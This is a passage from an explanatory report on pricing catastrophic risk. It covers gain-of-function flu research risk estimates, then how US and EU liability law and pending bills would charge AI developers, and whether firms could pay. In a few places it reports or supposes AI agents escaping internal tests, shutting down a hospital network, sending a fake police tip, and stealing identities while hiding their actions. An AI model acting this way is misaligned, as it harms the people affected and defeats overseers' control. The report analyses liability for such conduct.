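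To reduce paperwork, the assessors could set one fee for each broad category of experiment. But like Jones's tax on chips, such a fee would cost a careful laboratory as much as a careless one, so it would discourage dangerous types of research without making each experiment safer.

Either route might drive research to countries that don't charge for risk. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that many scientists would leave the top laboratories for this reason. They also suggest that leading journals could refuse certain papers unless the laboratory shows proof of insurance. This would remove much of the reward for moving, but only for scientists who want to publish. Journals would also have to do something new. In a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals, none reported refusing a paper on security grounds.

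The three authors do not choose between insurance and a fee. Insurance seems better suited to accidents, which can be traced to a particular laboratory, and a fee to misuse, which often can't be. A government could require insurance for accidents and charge a fee for misuse and for damage above the cap.

### What would the price be?

Lipsitch and Inglesby, who supported the funding pause, published the kind of calculation that either route would need. They estimated the risk of making flu viruses more transmissible in biosafety level 3 laboratories, which have the second-highest level of containment. US records showed 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year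 that a laboratory does this work.

Past flu pandemics have infected between 24% and 38% of the world's population, and the new strain might kill anywhere from 1% to 60% of the people it infected. From all this, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. At $10 million a life, each laboratory's charge would be between $20 billion and $14 trillion a year.

The article's published figures are inconsistent. It gives 2 million deaths for the mildest pandemic, but a 0.01% chance of that would be only 200 expected deaths, not the 2,000 it reports. If 24% of seven billion people catch the virus and 1% of them die, about 17 million people die, and a 0.01% chance of that is roughly 1,700 expected deaths. The 2,000 is therefore about right, and the 2 million seems to be the mistake.

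In January 2015, Fouchier used the same infection records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* and reached a very different answer. He argued that Lipsitch and Inglesby had relied on the record of ordinary laboratories and ignored the special precautions in his own. He estimated that someone in his ten-person facility would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) responded in the same issue with *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

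| Why the risk might be lower | Reduction according to Fouchier | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access | About 14 times | No infections in 2,044 laboratory-years could still mean a true rate of 0.15% a year |
| Staff handle the virus in airtight cabinets, have extensive training and work with animals in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
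| Staff are vaccinated | About 3 times | The recorded infection rate already reflects vaccination against many pathogens |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times | The recorded rate already reflects prompt treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 times | Closer to 5 to 8 times, and only if somebody notices the infection |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 times | The number is arbitrary, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
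| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times | The case for the experiments was that ferrets show what could happen in people |

Multiplied together, these reductions make the risk about 40 million times smaller. Fouchier's price would then be between about $400 and $420,000 a year, even with Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, which he considers unrealistically high. A laboratory could pay that out of an ordinary grant, but no laboratory could do the work at a price of $20 billion or more.

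Fouchier is right, and his critics agree, that a laboratory with better precautions should get a lower figure. The critics also list reasons why their own estimate might be too high, including that a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But Fouchier wrongly multiplies the effects of the safeguards as if each would work whether or not the others had failed. In three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently reported, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. A mistake like that bypasses the cabinets, the vaccinations and the quarantine together, because the people infected work elsewhere and don't know they have been exposed.

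Suppose there is a one in a million chance each year that such a mistake infects somebody, and a 5% chance that the infection then spreads. An outbreak from this cause alone would be more than a thousand times as likely as Fouchier estimated. His figure can be right only if such mistakes almost never happen, but according to the records they do happen.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also noticed that Fouchier's last argument undermines the case for the research. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually mild in people, the experiments are safer, but they also reveal less about which wild viruses threaten people. This could cause trouble for the pricing scheme, which has one group of experts assess the risk and another assess the scientific merit. A laboratory could tell the risk assessors that its virus would hardly spread among humans, and tell the grant reviewers that the same virus shows how a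 human pandemic might begin. To prevent this, the two groups would have to work from the same assumptions.

Gryphon's figures suggest a price somewhere in between. Its report estimated that an outbreak of ordinary flu from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying this by its range for the yearly chance of a pandemic gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, or $800 million to $800 billion for all US research of this type. Shared among the 18 or so NIH projects, the charge would be very roughly $44 million to $44 billion each, and including the risk of misuse would double it. The death tolls are for natural flu strains, so the charge could be higher for a virus deliberately made worse. At the bottom of this range, a funder might pay for an exceptionally important experiment and turn down the rest, which was the aim of the proposal, but over most of the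 range the charge would work like a ban.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an explicit estimate is worth having even when it is very uncertain, because people can then see exactly where they disagree. The dispute over the ferret experiments supports this. A general argument about whether the work was too dangerous became an argument about a few numbers, some of which researchers could investigate, such as how often an infection goes unnoticed. But a government charging a fee would have had to choose a figure before researchers had the answers, and that choice would have determined whether the research continued.

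### Would laboratories hide their accidents?

Both routes depend on good accident records but could make those records worse. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on four infections, and they think laboratories in most countries report too few. If reporting a near miss raised a laboratory's premium, its managers would have a reason to keep quiet about anything outsiders hadn't noticed. Other laboratories would not learn from the mistake, and doctors might hear about an infection too late to contain it. Missing reports would also make the price too low.

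Cotton-Barratt and colleagues anticipated this danger in their 2017 article. They proposed that the public assessors could ignore recent accidents, or that the law could forbid insurers to raise a premium because of one. But a laboratory with a bad record would then pay no more than one with a good record. Insurers could partly solve this problem by basing premiums on precautions they can inspect, such as airtight cabinets and staff training. They would still miss some of the risk, because investigators have been unable to find a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

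The law can also require laboratories to report accidents. Institutions that receive NIH money must currently report significant accidents within 30 days and any possible exposure at the two highest containment levels immediately, according to NIH's (2026) summary of proposed changes. The draft rules published in August 2026 would keep a duty to report every incident at those levels, including potential exposures. Such a duty works best for accidents that leave evidence. A worker who notices a torn glove while alone can still say nothing, and a charge that rises with every report would make silence more tempting.

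### What governments did instead

The US government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review framework, usually known as P3CO. A group in the federal health department examined the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them, and considered, among other things, whether the likely benefits justified the risks. A broader 2024 policy gave research institutions a larger part in the reviews, but neither policy required anyone to put a price on the risk.

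In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research, and NIH began terminating or suspending projects under it the following month. The government set out its lasting rules in July 2026 in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". It prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such work, concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

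The policy still lets the government fund research that only might turn out to be dangerous, but the institution, the funding agency and an independent government-wide body must review it first. These reviews must analyze risks and benefits, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The reviewers therefore have to make the same comparison that Gryphon could not complete.

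The ban was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Some infectious disease experts warned that it could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Farquhar and colleagues made a related objection to fixed rules in 2017, arguing that more important research can justify more risk. That argument has force if the price of an experiment is near Gryphon's lower figure, but almost none if Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, because a charge of $20 billion a year would have stopped the ferret experiments too.

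No government appears to have tried either version of the charge. In 2017, Farquhar and colleagues found no working insurance market for these risks. The following year, companies told a meeting in London that there were no international standards for assessing the risks of such experiments, which insurers would need to decide whom to cover. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, planned a working group on the problem for 2019. The American policy of 2026 relies on prohibitions, reviews and penalties, including the loss of funding for up to five years, and does not charge compliant institutions for the remaining risk.

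## What the law would make an AI developer pay, and the bills that would change it

American law would not normally make an AI developer pay for all of a model's expected harm. Negligence is the rule that clearly applies to developers today, so they pay only for harm that their own carelessness causes. Two hypothetical cases show how much this leaves out. In the first, a stranger uses a model to make a pathogen and releases it in a city. In the second, an AI agent escapes from a company's internal test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and shuts down a hospital's computer network, and patients die.

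Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) explain the rules for such cases in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main rule for AI, with some changes.

### Duty and reasonable care

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty covers AI developers even if legislators never pass a law about AI. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only its customers. The hospital's patients and the people infected in the city could therefore sue, but would then have to show that the developer had been careless.

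Courts give a lot of weight to industry practice, so a company that skips a precaution most developers take will probably look negligent. The RAND primer lists precautions that developers may want to adopt for this reason, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, watching for dangerous use and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Since the escape in July 2026, a jury might also expect a developer to isolate any agent it tests for hacking skills.

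The primer says that developers face "considerable liability exposure", while Weil thinks current law requires too little of them. They mostly agree about the law, but the primer focuses on careless developers and Weil is worried about careful ones. In Noema, Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a model, but someone then gets around its safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

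Nobody can be sure what a jury will consider reasonable, though, and tort law differs from state to state. This uncertainty can make a developer more careful. In the invented project, the developer earns $50 billion from the 1% version if the $10 billion safety method is certain to count as reasonable care. If there were a 40% chance that a jury would insist on the $40 billion method, the developer would expect to pay $40 billion in damages. Its expected payoff would fall to $10 billion, so it would do better to release the 0.1% version and earn $20 billion. But another developer might underestimate this risk and take too little care.

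Proving carelessness can also be expensive. The company usually holds the evidence, and a plaintiff who needs experts to find it may settle for less or never sue. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer negligence when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. An agent that broke into a hospital's network would qualify. The proposal extends the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets juries infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened.

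### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

The plaintiff must also show that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. In the hospital case, computer records might show how the agent got out and whether better isolation would have stopped it. The pathogen case is harder because the victims would have to find out how the attacker made the pathogen, then show that the missing safeguard would have stopped him. He might have succeeded anyway with a textbook or another company's model.

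Courts normally require proof that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an attacker had a 60% chance of success with the model's help and would have had a 40% chance without it. If the attack succeeds, the probability that the help made the difference is only one in three, so the developer owes nothing, even though the model raised the chance of success by half. If the attacker would have had a 20% chance without the help, that probability is two in three, and the developer may owe the full loss. Tort law would therefore make developers pay more reliably for helping novices than for helping experts who might have succeeded alone.

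Under strict liability, the victims would still have to connect the model to the pathogen, but they would no longer have to name a precaution the developer should have taken and show that it would have worked.

### When a criminal does the damage

The doctrine of proximate cause also limits liability for harm too remote from the defendant's conduct. The developer in the pathogen case would argue that the attacker, not the company, killed the victims. Most American courts would still hold the developer liable if it negligently enabled a crime that it could reasonably have foreseen, according to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey. But some courts require that the crime was especially easy to foresee, and others may refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable crimes. States already disagree about this kind of liability for crimes committed with guns.

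AI companies have made foreseeability easier to prove by discussing the danger in public. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model could do so. A defendant could reply that no AI-assisted biological attack has happened yet.

Even so, courts don't make every business responsible for what its customers do. Car dealers have no duty to check that buyers have valid driving licences, although some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. A judge who applied the same reasoning to the developer of a general-purpose model could end the pathogen case before it reached a jury.

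In the hospital case, the developer has no criminal to blame. It might instead blame the agent for acting on its own, but a California law now prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The hospital case is therefore easier to win than the pathogen case, where the damage could be much greater.

### Is an AI model a product?

Victims could also sue under products liability, which makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of defective products (Institute for Law & AI, *Insuring emerging risks*, 2025). But since 1998, the guidance that many judges follow has tested a product's design by comparing its risks with its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the designer was negligent (*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*).

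Product liability may not apply to AI. Courts generally apply ordinary negligence to services, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot. The parties to that case and four related ones agreed to settle in January 2026, so the lawsuit will not produce an appeals court ruling on the question.

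Even if models are products, this kind of liability applies only to products that companies sell or distribute. It would probably not help the hospital, because the agent escaped from an internal test before anyone had bought it. Ramakrishnan points out that it would also not cover harm from stolen models and from many models that companies publish for free. In the pathogen case, the attacker might have paid for the model, but the victims would still have to show that it was defective. That could be hard, because the ability to teach biology that made the model useful to him also makes it useful to doctors.

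### Which losses count

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. With limited exceptions, people cannot recover purely financial losses or compensation for distress alone. The families of the dead patients could claim damages, but the hospital might struggle to recover income it lost while its network was down unless it could show damage to its property.

This matters even more in a pandemic. A restaurant that closes because its customers are afraid of infection has lost money but has no injury or damaged property to sue over. Much of the economic cost of a pandemic comes from losses like this, so a developer could lose every lawsuit without paying for them.

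Such gaps have different effects under the two liability rules. Under negligence, if the developer of the invented project could count on courts accepting the $10 billion method as reasonable care, it would adopt that method as long as it otherwise expected to pay more than 2% of the harm. That is the share at which its liability for the $500 billion in expected harm would equal the $10 billion it saved on safety. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the 0.1% version only if it expected to pay more than a third of the harm. Otherwise, the 1% version would be more profitable. A legislature that wanted strict liability to produce the safest version would therefore also need to make most of the losses recoverable. Both calculations assume that the developer could pay what it owed.

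### The "abnormally dangerous activity" test

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The usual test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a guide to the law that the American Law Institute writes for judges. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

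*Foreseeable.* This is the easiest part to meet, because the developers themselves warn about the risks.

A risk can be *highly significant* because the harm is likely or because it would be severe. A small chance of a pandemic might qualify, but the judge would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ widely.

For strict liability to apply, the risk must remain *even when everyone takes reasonable care*. In the hypothetical project, a developer that spends $10 billion on safety still leaves a 1% chance of disaster. If reasonable care can do no better, the case for strict liability is strong. It is weaker if reasonable care includes the $40 billion method. Someone who misuses AI to release a pathogen is not taking reasonable care, so a court could find that this risk disappears when everyone does. It could then impose strict liability for harm caused by escaped agents but not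 by terrorists.

Weil thinks frontier training clearly meets the condition that an activity not be in common usage, because few companies can afford the computing power. But the *Restatement*'s commentary treats supplying electricity as common even when only one company does it, because that company's wires reach most homes. By that reasoning, deploying a model to millions of users could be common even if training it is not.

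Weil believes the evidence supports strict liability, since reasonable care may not reduce the risk of catastrophe enough. He concedes that it would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" for courts to treat any software project as abnormally dangerous, and that they probably wouldn't do so if they applied existing law mechanically. But he objected when a critic said he had accepted that AI was very unlikely to fit the test for abnormally dangerous activities. He argues that courts should extend the category if they find the arguments about extinction persuasive, because the reasons for it also apply to AI.

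Ramakrishnan thinks courts would reject a general rule of strict liability for misuse, and would be right to do so. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency, and another that makes sending emails so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Few people would want either developer to pay just because its model was useful.

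These examples are a good reason not to make developers strictly liable for everything people do with a model. They are a weaker objection to Weil's proposal, because strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kinds of harm that make the activity abnormally dangerous. A court could apply strict liability to an engineered pandemic and negligence to the programming lesson.

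Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can account for benefits to people who never pay the developer. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. A developer that must pay for all the attacks but earns little from the defence may withhold the model from both groups, which is the same problem as in the 1% version of the invented project.

Under either rule, liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers and telling the public about them, because plaintiffs can use the findings in court. This incentive is probably stronger under negligence, where a plaintiff may win by showing that the company ignored an internal warning. Under strict liability, the company may have to pay even if it didn't know about the danger, so it gains less from not knowing. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change in liability law can fully solve the problem,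 and that governments also need to make sure developers investigate the risks before anyone gets hurt.

Judges may get more guidance from the American Law Institute, which in October 2024 approved a project to draft principles on civil liability for AI, starting from existing tort law. Ramakrishnan is a participant.

### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said the government will not give AI companies a "liability shield" and that they "can slow down any time they want to", Pringle reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

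On 9 October 2026 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The Force threatened consequences but did not specify them.

Taken literally, Bessent's demand that developers be liable for what they build is a demand for strict liability. Existing law mostly applies a negligence standard, under which a careful developer would pay nothing.

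Legal experts doubt that existing law is clear enough to hold even careless companies liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they ask models to do.

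In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through fake emails and hides what it is doing. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution by the developer that would have prevented the theft. If they can't, nobody has to pay, although a person who did the same thing would be a criminal.

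### Bills that would raise the price

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, which is now an open question. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. The bill also includes a strict liability claim, according to Mondaq. Victims would have four years to sue, and developers could not use their terms of service to make users give up the right to sue.

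The bill mostly makes a negligence-like claim easier to win. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which criticises the bill, quotes its wording on a developer's "failure to exercise reasonable care". Victims suing over a bad design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. They would not have to if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court could sometimes infer a defect from the kind of accident (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). That might help the families of the hospital's patients if the law treated an agent still in testing as a product.

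In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a longer draft, the Trump America AI Act, with similar legal claims. It would also let people recover for financial loss, damaged reputations and psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). This could make a large difference after a pandemic if courts let the restaurant owner claim for lost business.

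Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. It covers only hacking, so it would apply to the hospital case but not the pathogen case. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and the developer failed to install reasonable safeguards. A company operating an agent would be liable if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage. Developers could also face criminal charges, and Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to risk prison, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports. However, a developer with reasonable safeguards would still pay nothing for the remaining risk.

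Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which became public the same month, would change that by making developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. If it covered all the harm and the developer could pay, it would have the same effect as the full charge in the invented project.

In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill for strict liability. The bill would let victims sue for up to six years after discovering an injury and would stop frontier developers from passing the cost to others by contract. Without the limit on contracts, a developer could require its business customers to repay any damages it owed, and would then have less reason to make its AI model safe.

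Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, is narrower. It would apply when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer would pay if neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on the defendant's state of mind, so the court would presume that the system had the state of mind it would infer from the same conduct in a human. The developer could rebut that presumption. The bill would cover the identity thief and probably the hospital agent, but not the pathogen, because the user intended that harm.

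| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Price of the remaining risk for a careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A defective AI system causes harm | Mostly unchanged |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It fails to install reasonable safeguards against hacking | Unchanged |
| Trahan's draft | Its AI causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Close to the expected harm, if victims can recover all their losses |
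| Rhode Island SB 358 | An AI system commits what would be a tort, and no user or intermediary intended or could have foreseen it | Higher for agents acting on their own, unchanged for deliberate misuse |

By mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals or any other federal AI law, and it was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The article also reports that Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which would let the government block dangerous models.

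### A bill that would have lowered it

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed in 2026, would instead limit liability. A frontier developer that had published reports on its safety practices would not be liable for a harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

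Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, and it is harder to prove than negligence. Suppose a court would find releasing the invented model without the $10 billion method negligent but not reckless. The developer would adopt the method under ordinary negligence, but under the Illinois bill it could publish its reports, release the 5% version and earn an extra $10 billion. Society would then lose $300 billion on average instead of gaining $90 billion.

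The threshold would also mean that a developer could owe damages for carelessly injuring 50 people but nothing for carelessly killing a million. The worst outcomes make up most of a frontier model's expected harm, so the bill would have removed liability for the outcomes where society most needs it.

Limits on liability can make sense when an activity greatly benefits outsiders. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* cites Covid-19 vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches, which both received legal protection. But American regulators authorise vaccines and license launches beforehand, whereas the Illinois bill required developers only to publish reports. A limit on liability is much easier to defend if somebody outside the company has already checked that the risk is worth taking.

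Illinois enacted a different law, Senate Bill 315, which Anthropic supported and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, report incidents within 72 hours (24 if lives are in immediate danger), and have an independent audit every year (NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). The law does not charge developers for risk, but it may help people who sue them. If an audit criticised a company's safeguards and the company did nothing, a jury might well find it negligent.

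Bessent has accused AI companies of asking for another exemption from liability, this time from the federal government, but Amodei seems to have requested something else in his September essay. According to FedScoop, he wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies. Hawley has criticised the industry for seeking an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. An antitrust waiver could help rivals agree to slow down without weakening accident victims' claims.

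### The European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and expressly covers AI systems. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either or both. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products.

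Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, including death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it solely for work, and for lost or corrupted data, if they do not use the data for work at all. The hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its network under the directive. Its patients could sue over a defective system that a company had supplied commercially, but probably not over an agent that escaped from an internal test. If a criminal used a defective model to make a pathogen, the criminal's role would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the victims, but they would still have to prove that the model was defective.

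Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence should not protect a developer that knew about a danger but could not fix it.

In 2022 the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules, such as the hospital's, therefore still depend on each country's law.

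## When the damage exceeds what the developer can pay

A court can order a developer to pay any sum, but the victims can collect only what the developer has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company can't lose more than its $100 million. This makes it judgment-proof, like the universities that could not pay for an epidemic. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on making it safe.

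Suppose a strictly liable developer has assets of A. If the harm H is greater than A, the developer pays A and the victims bear the rest. Its expected bill is not p(x)H but

p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. In the invented project, a developer with $200 billion expects to pay 5% of $200 billion for the most dangerous version. That is $10 billion, although the expected harm is $500 billion.

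| What the developer has to lose | Payoff, 5% version | Payoff, 1% version | Payoff, 0.1% version | Version it releases | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | +$50bn | +$48bn | +$19.8bn | 5% | −$300bn |
| $1.4tn | −$10bn | +$36bn | +$18.6bn | 1% | +$90bn |
| $4tn | −$140bn | +$10bn | +$16bn | 0.1% | +$150bn |

If the developer has $200 billion to lose, it releases the 5% version, just as it would if nobody could sue. If it has $1.4 trillion to lose, it spends $10 billion on safety and releases the 1% version. Having more to lose therefore leads the developer to release a much safer version, but it would choose the safest one only if it had more than about $3.3 trillion to lose.

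Each of these thresholds is the cost of a precaution divided by the reduction in probability it achieves. The first $10 billion cuts the risk by 4 percentage points, so it is worth spending for any developer with more than $250 billion at stake. The next $30 billion cuts the risk by only 0.9 points. When further precautions cost more and achieve less, as they do here, a developer must have much more at stake before it will pay for them.

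Limited assets also weaken the incentive to drop a bad project. In the earlier variant, where the benefits are only $80 billion and no version is safer than the 1% one, release costs society $30 billion on average. A developer with $1.4 trillion in assets would still expect to earn $36 billion, and would drop the project only if it had more than $5 trillion to lose.

Some precautions, such as a way to shut down escaped agents within hours, make a disaster smaller rather than less likely. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a precaution that would reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion is worth $80 billion to society, but nothing to a developer with $1.4 trillion, which would go bankrupt either way.

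Shavell finds that this problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because taking the required care eliminates liability instead of only making it less likely. The difference is small in this example. If courts required the $40 billion method, the developer would adopt it once it had $3 trillion to lose, compared with $3.3 trillion under strict liability.

### How much could Anthropic pay?

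Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, so outsiders can now compare its wealth with the cost of a catastrophe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that investors valued it at an estimated $965 billion in May and that it could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion when it goes public. The table compares these figures with the estimated $16 trillion cost of Covid-19. Its last column shows which version of the invented project a developer would release if that sum were all it had to lose.

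| Measure of Anthropic's wealth | Amount | Share of $16tn | Version released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on hand | $131bn | 0.8% | 5% |
| Valuation in May 2026 | $965bn | 6% | 1% |
| Possible valuation at the share sale | $2tn | 12.5% | 1% |

Even the largest figure would cover only an eighth of the cost of another Covid-19, and the victims could not collect anything close to it, because a market valuation is a guess about future profits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that the value of AI companies depends on the technology continuing to spread. After a disaster, customers might leave and governments might ban the models.

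Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that AI start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and expertise, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Staff can also leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce non-compete agreements. Anthropic might raise money from investors to pay a $20 billion bill, but it could hardly do so for a $10 trillion bill, because the victims would have a claim on whatever the investors put in.

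Other creditors would also want their share. Anthropic's contracts for chips, data centres and other computing capacity could cost it as much as $807 billion over the next ten years, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of these contracts are conditional, so the company may spend less. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one of them, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If a disaster cut off Anthropic's revenue, such bills would quickly use up its cash. Insurance would not fill the gap. It didn't even cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

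For deterrence, however, the market value is the better measure, because shareholders lose all of it if the company fails, even if victims recover little. Anthropic might therefore behave like the developer that chooses the 1% version, even though we would expect it to choose the 5% version if we considered only its cash.

But not all of this deterrence comes from tort law. If a disaster would wipe out $1.8 trillion of a $2 trillion company's value even without a lawsuit, liability adds only the remaining $200 billion to what shareholders could lose.

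### What shareholders and managers can lose

Shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts. This rule, known as limited liability, lets people invest in a company without risking their homes. It also means that someone who invests $1 million loses at most $1 million, however many people the company's models kill.

Large companies can also limit their liability by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Victims could then collect from the parent company only if a court "pierced the corporate veil", which Shavell lists as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem. So even if the parent is as wealthy as Alphabet or Microsoft, victims might not be able to collect from it.

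Managers may not look as far ahead as shareholders. Trout cites sociological research finding that people who hold a job for a few years and answer to investors every quarter are badly placed to prevent very rare accidents. If a disaster were going to happen in the next ten years, and each year were equally likely, a manager who planned to leave after three would have a 70% chance of being gone before it happened.

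The law could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets before starting a project. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions but may also keep out firms that should be allowed to operate. A $10 trillion minimum would block all three versions of the hypothetical project, including the 0.1% version, whose expected harm is only $10 billion.

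### When nobody is left to sue

A developer bankrupted by liability loses everything it has, but after human extinction it would pay nothing, because there would be no plaintiffs or courts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and notes that governments couldn't pay for extinction either.

This can leave a developer paying for only a small part of the risk it creates. In Weil's example from the first section, extinction accounts for nearly all of the $81 billion of expected harm. Even a developer with unlimited money would expect to pay only $1 billion, the expected harm from the smaller disaster.

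In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Extinction and a pandemic that nobody can trace to the model that helped start it both resemble the second problem, so more assets would not help. A developer can be charged for extinction only beforehand, for example through a fee or punitive damages in smaller accidents.

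### When the government pays

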